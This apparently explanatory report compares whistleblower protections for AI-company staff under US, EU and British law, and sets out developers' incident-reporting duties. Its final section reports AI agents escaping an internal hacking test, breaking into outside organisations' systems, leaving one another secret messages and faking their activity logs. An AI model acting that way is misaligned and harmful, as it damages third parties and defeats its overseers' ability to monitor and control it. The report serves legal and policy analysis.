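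### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, is broader than California's in two ways. It covers former employees and independent contractors as well as current employees. It also protects someone who reasonably believes that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the activity is illegal. LawAI notes that a significant danger to even one person can be enough, compared with more than 50 in SB 53.

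Under New York law, an employee can make the disclosure to a supervisor or to a public body, including a legislature and its members. Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. The law waives this step in several situations, including when the danger is imminent and serious, the employee reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence, or a supervisor already knows and will not act. This compromise between internal and outside reporting is much like the one in the later version of De George's conditions. An employee who wins a claim can get the job back, lost pay and other compensation, and in the worst cases punitive damages.

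Illinois also protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger, and according to LawAI it requires only a good-faith belief.

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier safety laws, the RAISE Act and S.B. 315. As with SB 53, the duties in these laws matter to whistleblowers because the general statutes protect reports of a breach of law. An evaluator in a San Francisco developer's New York office may have better protection for reporting a danger than a colleague at headquarters who ran the same test.

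### Federal securities law

Two federal laws protect people who report fraud on investors. Neither covers reports of danger alone, but a developer that hides a bad test result from the public may also be hiding it from its shareholders.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. It protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, certain other frauds, or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. They can report to a supervisor, a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, or a member or committee of Congress. The remedies for retaliation are reinstatement, back pay with interest, and compensation for costs such as legal fees.

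The Supreme Court extended this protection in *Lawson v. FMR* to people who work for a public company's contractors. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes how badly the law worked before such corrections. Two senators complained that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases had failed under the Labor Department's narrow readings of the law, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress closed the subsidiary gap in 2010, which matters for AI because some leading laboratories, such as Google DeepMind, are subsidiaries.

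The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more generous but protects fewer people. It offers double back pay, and a whistleblower whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. Awards have become less common. According to the law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the SEC paid $60 million in awards in its 2025 financial year, far less than in earlier years.

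Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, reported suspected securities violations to senior management and was fired before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him from retaliation, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC. An employee who follows the usual ethical advice and reports inside the company first may therefore lose Dodd-Frank's double back pay.

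Employees of an AI company have more legal protection once it goes public. Fraud rules apply to a private company that sells shares to investors, so its employees can report fraud to the SEC and rely on Dodd-Frank. But if they report it only to a manager, neither Dodd-Frank nor Sarbanes-Oxley protects them. Once the company registers its shares for public trading, Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports too. The company must also regularly describe its risks to investors, which creates more published statements that an internal test result could contradict. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been publicly traded for years.

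A separate part of Sarbanes-Oxley also applies to private companies. It criminalises retaliating against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. Gitau and colleagues note that few whistleblower cases fit that description.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main proposal to replace this patchwork is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors of almost any business, with no threshold for computing power or revenue.

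Employees could report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed. They could report it to regulators, law enforcement, any member or committee of Congress, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, and the report would be protected.

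An employee would complain to the Department of Labor first, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or send the dispute to private arbitration first.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have interpreted it for three decades. They have not required the danger to be catastrophic, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The words before that phrase, "failure to appropriately respond", are new to federal whistleblower law.

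Gitau and colleagues want to delete them. They argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, even a cosmetic one. It is unclear what "appropriately" requires, and Gitau and colleagues expect courts to take years to settle it.

Gitau and colleagues somewhat overstate the double burden. The bill protects a report of conduct that the person reasonably believes to be a violation, so an employee would need good grounds for thinking the company's response inadequate but would not have to prove it. A legislator might also reasonably want to give a company the chance to fix a problem. The wording does more harm to early warnings. An evaluator who finds a danger on Monday, with the release planned for Wednesday, may need to speak before the company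 has responded, and could hardly say on Monday that it had failed to. Since early warnings are the most useful kind, they are probably right that the bill would be better without these words.

They identify other gaps too. Because the bill covers only breaches of federal law, an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 could not rely on that part of it. Foreign staff could still lose their visas, because the ban on retaliation does not mention immigration status. The bill never protects employees who go public. It also omits the quick court orders available under SB 53, so an employee might wait a long time for any relief. Koch's organisation campaigns for such laws and supports the bill, so its criticisms are more credible than an opponent's would be.

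The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day it was introduced, according to the Senate's record, and the tracking site Legisletter's page, *S. 1792*, listed no later action in June 2026. That month, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as a law it must pass. Grassley's original text already includes contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to them.

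In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if any senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The defence bill was also unfinished in mid-November, when Defense Daily's *Kaine* quoted Senator Tim Kaine as expecting Congress to settle it at the same time as defence spending. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

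The House of Representatives has a companion to Grassley's bill and a wider package of AI bills. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which included whistleblower protections. They then split it into separate bills, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to publish information about their models, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. In September it was still in committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined vote in December.

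Trahan's office says the package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. This could affect whistleblowers even if Congress never passes a whistleblower law, because much of what California employees can now safely report consists of SB 53 breaches. Section 1102.5 would still protect employees who reported breaches of the new federal duties. The final wording would determine whether SB 53's separate protection for reporting a danger survived.

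### One test result under each law

Suppose an evaluator at a large frontier developer tests whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. In one run, the model gives correct instructions for the hardest step in producing a dangerous virus, but its answers are vaguer in two repeat runs. The company releases the model with a system card that does not mention the result. The evaluator wants to tell a government official.

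| Law | Is the report protected? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Only if it concerns a breach of law | Whether the system card misstates the risk, or the company skipped a safeguard that its framework required |
| California, SB 53's protection for reporting dangers | Probably | Whether one strong run in three gives reasonable cause to believe that there is a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
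| New York, section 740, if the evaluator works there | Probably | Whether the danger is substantial and specific, and whether the evaluator told the employer first or had a recognised reason not to |
| Illinois's general law, if the evaluator works there | Probably | Whether the evaluator honestly believes that the danger is substantial and specific |
| Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank | Only if it concerns fraud or a breach of securities rules | What the company told investors about its tests, whether its shares are publicly traded, and whether the evaluator told the SEC |
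| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it | Perhaps | Whether repeating the test twice and releasing the model was an appropriate response |

The missing result is not necessarily a breach, because the developer may have run the test outside its framework. The evaluator's position is much stronger if the test contradicts a statement in the system card, such as a statement that no test produced useful instructions. The report then concerns a possible breach of law, which any employee in California may disclose without estimating how many people might die.

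The company would probably argue in its defense under SB 53 that the instructions were already available elsewhere. The act does not cover risks from information that anyone can find in substantially similar form without using a model. Before reporting, the evaluator would therefore want to know whether the same steps appear in published papers.

Legal protection depends more than it should on small changes in the facts. If the model had explained how to bomb a stadium with conventional explosives, SB 53's protection for reporting dangers would not apply, though New York's and Illinois's laws still might. A contract evaluator would lose both California protections but keep New York's. If that evaluator gave the same result to a newspaper, none of the laws in the table would clearly protect the disclosure.

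### Proving retaliation

An employee who makes a protected disclosure must still connect it to the punishment. Under SB 53, the employee must show that the disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor, meaning one of the reasons for the employer's action. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The same test applies to claims under section 1102.5, and Grassley's bill uses a similar one, taken from an aviation safety law.

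Gitau and colleagues explain that California's SB 497 creates a rebuttable presumption of retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected disclosure. Section 1107.1 does not contain this presumption, so a covered employee who reported only a danger that broke no law may not benefit from it.

As written, these rules favour employees, but a disputed dismissal at OpenAI shows why they may not be enough. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised and attributed it to "sexual discrimination against a male employee". She denies discriminating against anyone.

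An employee who brought a claim would first have to show that the law protected her objections. An argument that a product is too risky to launch may be only a difference of judgment. Section 1102.5 would protect her if she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break a law, such as one that protects children. SB 53's protection for reporting dangers would probably not help, because harm to individual children over time is unlikely to meet the single-incident rule.

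The timing would then count in her favour, and under SB 497 it might be enough to require the company to respond. But OpenAI's stated reason, if true, could justify a dismissal by itself. A court would want to know when the discrimination complaint arrived and whether its investigator was independent of the people she had criticised. It would also compare her treatment with that of other executives who had faced similar complaints. Almost all of this evidence is in the company's files, and some of it concerns another employee's privacy.

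Both accounts could also be partly true. A company might receive a genuine complaint about an employee and punish her more severely because she had become inconvenient. Under the contributing-factor test, she could still win unless the company proved that it would have fired her anyway.

Employers can prepare for such disputes. Debevoise, which advises companies, recommends that they investigate thoroughly, document their work well, and get legal advice before acting against anyone who has raised a concern. This is sensible and may prevent some retaliation. But a company that does this may have a carefully written record of its reasons by the time it dismisses a whistleblower, while the employee may have lost access to the messages that would cast doubt on those reasons.

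## What European and British law protects

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to a manager or an official. European Union and British laws also protect people who go public if they meet certain conditions, which differ between the two.

### What Article 87 covers

The EU's AI Act sets rules for companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based. *Article 87* of the act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act. This protection began on 2 August 2026, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026).

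Before then, the directive protected a report about AI only if the report also concerned a subject already covered, such as product safety or privacy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, so the directive already applied. The argument still matters to anyone whose employer punished them for an earlier report.

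A directive tells EU countries what their own laws must achieve, so an employee who goes to court relies on national law. In a guide to the directive, Koivula and Koch report that every member state had adopted a law by July 2025. But in 2024 the European Commission found that several countries needed to improve the range of breaches they covered or their measures against retaliation. Some may also be slow to extend their laws to breaches of the AI Act.

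*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2019) protects people who learned of a breach through their work, whether they are employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants, former staff, or a supplier's workers. Their role does not matter, so a payroll clerk who sees an alarming file has the same protection as a safety researcher. The directive also protects people who help someone make a report, and colleagues or relatives whom the employer might punish for it. Neither California statute covers contractors like those on Anthropic's feedback platforms, but the directive would help them if EU law governed their contracts.

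### Only breaches count

The directive covers only reports about breaches of law, so it does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule. This is its main weakness for AI. Conduct that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose does count as a breach. The breach need not have happened yet. A reasonable suspicion that one is very likely can be enough, and so can evidence that someone is trying to hide one. The discloser needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true.

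The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The evaluator with evidence of a 2 percent chance of a deadly attack would need grounds to believe that the company had failed in one of these duties, even though the attack itself can be unlikely. If the company measured the risk, reduced it and accepted what remained, there may be no breach to report.

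It is unclear whether the directive helps someone worried about a model that a company uses only internally. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, according to the text at the Emerging Technology Observatory. A company's own daily use might count as putting a model into service, but Koivula and Koch consider the question open. SB 53 is clearer on this.

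Whether there is a breach can also depend on when the model was released. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that general-purpose models released in the EU before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A missing safeguard on one of those models may not yet breach the act.

### Reporting deadlines

Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a person can report to the company, a public authority, or both. EU countries must encourage people to report internally first when the company can deal with the problem effectively and there is no risk of retaliation, but protection does not depend on doing so. This is much less demanding than De George's requirement that employees exhaust every internal channel before going public.

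Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of acknowledging it, tell the person who made it what they have done or plan to do, and why. SB 53 requires more frequent updates, once a month, but the directive's channel is open to all of a company's workers.

A public authority must normally acknowledge a report within seven days. It has three months to give feedback, or six when the case justifies it, and must later communicate the outcome of any investigation.

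These periods add up. If an engineer reports internally on 1 September and the company acknowledges the report a week later, its answer is due by 8 December. An engineer who then reports to an authority may wait until March, or until June in a complicated case. Going straight to the authority in September would bring the answer forward to December or March, which is still too late to affect a release planned for the end of September.

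### When a person may go public

Article 15 of the directive protects a public disclosure if any of these conditions holds:

- the person reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit;
- the person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage; or
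- the person has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or would probably not work, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

The most important difference from American law is that a person in the EU can read in a statute when they may go public, while someone in California has to work out whether any protection exists at all.

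The directive's first condition requires a report to an authority in every case, although Koivula and Koch describe it as open to someone who has reported "internally or externally". An employee whose company ignores an internal complaint for three months therefore can't rely on this condition alone. It is also uncertain what counts as "appropriate action". For example, an authority might reply that it has opened an investigation while the model stays on sale.

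For an imminent release, the second condition matters more. The word "may" helps the discloser, who does not have to show that harm is certain. But a small chance of a catastrophe at some unknown date is hard to call imminent, and no court appears to have applied the test to an AI model. The argument is probably strongest when a developer is about to let anyone download a model, because the developer can't take it back, whereas it could switch off a model that runs only on its own computers.

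The third condition depends on the circumstances of the case. Evidence that managers are deleting test logs would fit it well, but a general belief that regulators are slow probably would not.

Article 15 allows national laws that protect people who speak directly to the press, and some countries may protect them more than the directive does. Others have restricted public disclosure, according to Koivula and Koch, so the national wording needs checking before any public disclosure.

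In court, a person who meets the directive's conditions only has to show that they made the report or disclosure and then suffered some harm, such as dismissal or a bad reference. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had good grounds. Under SB 53, by contrast, the employee must first show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The directive also protects people who reported anonymously and whose employers later identified them. Anyone who knowingly reports false information faces penalties.

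### The AI Office's three channels

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, runs three channels for reports from outside.

| Channel | Who can use it | Can they stay anonymous? | Can they report that a developer broke its duties for a general-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the company | Yes | Yes |
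| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | No | No |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build products on another company's model | No | Yes |

The whistleblower tool opened in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes an inbox through which people can send documents and answer questions anonymously. According to Pingen, the Office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within fourteen working days (almost three weeks) whether it has the authority to handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Someone who reports a model due out in three weeks may not learn whether the Office can handle the case until just before the release.

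Three staff members receive all the reports, and AIWI says they need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI is not neutral, because it advised the Office on its policies for the tool, but it acknowledges that it cannot verify whether the protections work in practice.

The directive gives people who report to an EU body the same protection as people who report to a national authority, so a report to the AI Office should also count towards the first condition for going public. This is slightly uncertain because Article 15 refers to the procedures for national authorities. A second report, to a national authority, would remove the doubt, but that may not be simple. Ireland, for example, had not yet chosen a body to receive reports about AI when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide.

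Anyone can use the complaints tool, but it covers only certain AI products, mainly those that a developer builds on its own model and those inside very large online platforms. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain developers' duties for the models themselves. A customer could use the tool to complain that a chatbot does not tell users they are talking to a machine, but not that its developer skipped a risk assessment.

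Companies that build on someone else's model can make that second complaint through the downstream channel, but they have reasons to hesitate. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that the Commission keeps the complainant's personal data for ten years after closing the file, and that the accused developer can see the file when defending itself. A small company might not want its main supplier to read its complaint.

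This leaves out independent researchers who test a model as ordinary customers and find evidence that the developer ignored a serious risk. They can still write to the AI Office, but none of the three channels fits their situation, and the directive protects only people who report information they acquired through work.

### What the Office can do with a report

Until August 2026, the AI Office could receive reports but had no formal power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers make an insider's report much more useful, because an engineer who can name a missing test and the week staff should have run it tells the Office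 what to ask for.

The Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to the 29th. Some went to developers and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. There appears to be no public evidence that a whistleblower prompted any of these requests, although the confidentiality rules might hide it.

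The Office may struggle to investigate many detailed reports at once. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). It can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expected more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). A quick order would be better than a fine for someone worried about a particular model.

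### An employee in California

Many of the people with the most to report to the AI Office work in California. If an engineer in San Francisco discovers that a developer released a model in Europe without an evaluation that the AI Act requires, the engineer can report it through the office's whistleblower tool. The act applies because the developer sells the model in Europe.

According to Koivula and Koch, the directive's ban on retaliation applies only if EU law governs the working relationship. They say this includes someone in California with an EU employment contract and someone in the EU with a foreign one, whatever their citizenship. An engineer with an ordinary California contract would instead have to rely on the AI Office to keep the report confidential.

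California law probably does not protect a report to the AI Office, because Section 1102.5 does not mention foreign law and SB 53 does not list the AI Office among the recipients for reports of danger. AIWI suggests that the SEC may offer some protection if the information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders, but the employee would have to follow the SEC's separate procedure.

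The missing evaluation might also breach the developer's own safety framework, and therefore SB 53. State law would protect a report to California's Attorney General about that breach. The engineer could send the same facts to both authorities, but if the company learned of both reports, it might claim that it had acted against the engineer because of the one to Brussels.

### The British test

Britain wrote rules for public disclosure before the EU did. In 1998, Parliament passed the Public Interest Disclosure Act, which added protections to the Employment Rights Act 1996.

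To be protected, a British worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show wrongdoing of certain kinds, including crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, danger to anyone's health or safety, and deliberate concealment of any of these. British law therefore covers dangers that break no law, which the directive does not. The wrongdoing can also happen abroad or breach foreign law, so an engineer in London could disclose that a developer had broken the EU's AI Act or SB 53.

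The conditions become stricter as the disclosure moves further from the employer. A worker who tells the employer needs only the reasonable beliefs already described. Someone who tells an official regulator must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that it falls within the regulator's field. The right regulator for an AI concern may be hard to find. The accounting firm Grant Thornton reviewed the system for the government, and its *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework* reports that the official list has no specific regulator for the technology sector.

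For a wider disclosure, such as one to a journalist, section 43G requires the worker to believe reasonably that the information is substantially true and not to act for personal gain. At least one of the following must also apply:

- the worker reasonably believes that the employer will punish them if they tell it or a regulator;
- no regulator on the list covers the problem, and the worker reasonably believes that someone is likely to hide or destroy evidence if the employer finds out; or
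- the worker has already told the employer or a regulator substantially the same thing.

Finally, the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. An employment tribunal considers who received the disclosure, how serious the problem is, whether it is continuing, and what the employer or regulator did after any earlier warning. It also considers whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality the employer owed to someone else, such as a customer, and whether the worker had followed the employer's own procedure.

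Section 43H drops the three conditions when the problem is "exceptionally serious". The worker still needs a reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain and must behave reasonably, especially in choosing whom to tell. A model that gives working instructions for a biological weapon might qualify. But a tribunal decides whether the problem was serious enough only after the worker has spoken.

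British law sets no general deadline for employers to reply to a disclosure. Outside certain regulated industries, employers have no general duty to investigate one or give feedback, as The Legal 500's *What The Government's Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026) explains. A worker who has told a manager and heard nothing must judge how long it is reasonable to wait.

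### Reform in Britain

The only change to these rules in 2026 added sexual harassment to the list of wrongdoing in April. A larger reform may follow. On 12 October, the government opened a consultation that runs until 8 January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026).

The UK government's consultation on whistleblowing asks whether the list of wrongdoing that workers are protected for reporting should change to reflect the risks of increasingly capable AI models. Stephenson Harwood's *The UK Government's New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026) mentions risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure. Danger to health or safety is already on the list, so the change would matter most for other kinds of harm, for example if a model could break into a bank's computers but no one had breached a clear legal duty.

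The government also asks whether people who report to a regulator should still have to believe that their information is substantially true. Dropping this requirement would help an evaluator who has one alarming result and cannot repeat the test. Another proposal would require private employers with at least 50 employees to have proper whistleblowing procedures and follow up on disclosures, much as the directive does. Slaughter and May expect this to have a limited practical effect, because most large and medium-sized companies already have such policies. Most probably do, but a legal duty would give workers something to enforce if their company ignored its policy.

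### The same disclosure under three systems

The OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poorly monitored tests are a useful comparison if we suppose that one of them then went to a newspaper, before any model escaped, and that today's laws applied.

In California, neither SB 53 nor the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would have expressly protected the employee.

In the EU, the emails would not have been enough either, because they went only to managers. The employee would have had to report to an authority and wait, or else show either that the danger was imminent or that an authority could not have dealt with it. The executives' answer about the release schedule is little evidence of how a regulator would have responded. The AI Act's exemption for testing before release might also mean that there was no breach of the act to disclose.

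British law would have been the most favourable on this point. The emails would have counted as the required earlier warning, and the executives' reply would have helped show that going further was reasonable. The employee would still have needed to connect the poor monitoring to a legal duty, a likely crime or a danger to someone's health or safety. That might have been hard before July, when nobody had yet seen what the models would do.

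The directive gives employees more certainty, since they can count the days until an authority's answer is due. The British test can allow a disclosure much sooner, but a worker who goes to a journalist after one week cannot know whether a tribunal will later decide that was long enough.

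## When the developer itself must report, and how to tell that it has not

Developers have their own reporting duties, and a breach of one can change a discloser's legal position. An evaluator who thinks a model is dangerous may have to argue about how likely it is to kill people, and how many. If the company also missed a legal deadline or published a false statement about the danger, the evaluator can report a breach of law instead. In California, any employee, whatever their job, may report such a breach to any government agency.

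The state depends on such reports. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) says that SB 53 has no systematic way to check that companies comply, so enforcement relies on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group was campaigning against the law as a national model, but it was right about this. In September 2026 California created a framework for independent AI audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*), but developers do not yet have to commission an audit.

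### Deadlines after an incident

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report can be very short. According to the text at Counsel Stack, it must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later.

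Only four kinds of event count:

- a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually happened; and
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception does not count.

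The first three require that someone has already been harmed. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that governments would presumably want the information sooner.

New York and Illinois use the same definition with shorter deadlines, but neither law is in force yet.

| Rules | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
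|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for an imminent risk, a suitable authority | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
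| Illinois, S.B. 315 | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

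Older summaries of the New York law are unreliable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, and replaced a computing-power test with the $500 million revenue threshold that California uses, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

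The event that starts the reporting period may also differ between New York and California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarised the earlier New York text as allowing 72 hours after "determination", compared with 15 days after "discovery" in California. A company has more control over when it determines something than over when it discovers it, so the final New York wording is needed to work out whether a report is late.

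Illinois's governor signed S.B. 315 in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law goes further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit. According to Latham & Watkins, that requirement doesn't begin until 2028.

In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Kodama and Chen list two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60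 days of resolving it. These reports must analyse the root cause, which makes them much more informative than California's. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has to show by other means that it complies with the act.

SB 53 gives all frontier developers the same duty to report incidents, but its penalties apply only to large ones. Employees of a smaller developer can still report a breach of that duty.

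### Duties that do not depend on an incident

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. This is the easiest duty for an outsider to check, because they only need to look for the report on the company's website on release day. A large developer must also review its safety framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and justify the change. Someone who keeps dated copies of the framework can check that too.

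The quarterly summaries on internal use are much harder to check. They have to cover only "any assessment" of catastrophic risk that a large developer has made, so a company that made none arguably has nothing to send. Arnold and Llerena warn about this kind of rule in general, because it gives companies a reason to assess less. An employee who finds that no summary went out should therefore check the company's framework. If the framework promises an assessment of internal use and the company never made one, that is a breach even if there was no summary to send.

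None of these rules requires a company to report a danger as such. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not require developers to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, though it protects a covered employee who reports the same danger to the Attorney General. Until an incident occurs, the employee may be the only person with any reason to report the danger.

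### False statements

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to reasonable statements made in good faith.

No deadline applies here, because the breach happens when the company makes the statement. Showing what the company knew at the time is difficult. For example, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 understated a risk because it did not account for biological-weapons filters having been switched off. If nobody involved in the report knew the filters were off, and their checks were reasonable, the exception would probably cover it, unless a dated message had warned them beforehand.

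The first public accusation under SB 53 shows that an outsider can identify a possible violation by comparing documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misbehaviour by models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had put the model in that category, and the group said the safeguards did not appear to have been in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safety report published with the model had clarified when the safeguards were needed.

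If the clarification matches how staff had always read the rule, there was probably no breach. If staff had read it the other way until the model was nearly ready, the clarification looks more like an excuse. Only internal documents from before the release could settle the question. An outsider can do little more than argue about the wording, but an employee who had seen those documents could provide strong evidence.

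### The disclosures of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not yet know where the agent had come from. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. They had escaped from an internal test of their hacking abilities. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Meta reported a similar case at about the same time.

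All of these disclosures were voluntary. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the rule on deceptive models could apply.

Arnold and Llerena analyzed that rule in July and thought the attack arguably did not meet it. They doubted that the models had deceived OpenAI, since the models might only have been using every available means to finish the task, and no public evidence showed that the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for evaluations probably did not cover the attack, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought the hardest element to meet was materially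 increased catastrophic risk, because the attack fell so far short of the mass deaths or billion-dollar damage that the law is meant to address.

Later evidence weakened the first of these doubts. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation that OpenAI had agreed to. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a good deal like deceiving the developer's monitoring. Snow had given his view more than two weeks before the investigation came out.

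Whether the attack showed materially increased catastrophic risk is still debatable. An incident can reveal a serious risk without causing much harm, and one in which models together conceal an attack from their developer may well do so. On balance, the case for a duty to report was stronger by September than the state's answer suggested. But an employee relying on it would have had to explain why the official responsible for receiving such reports was wrong.

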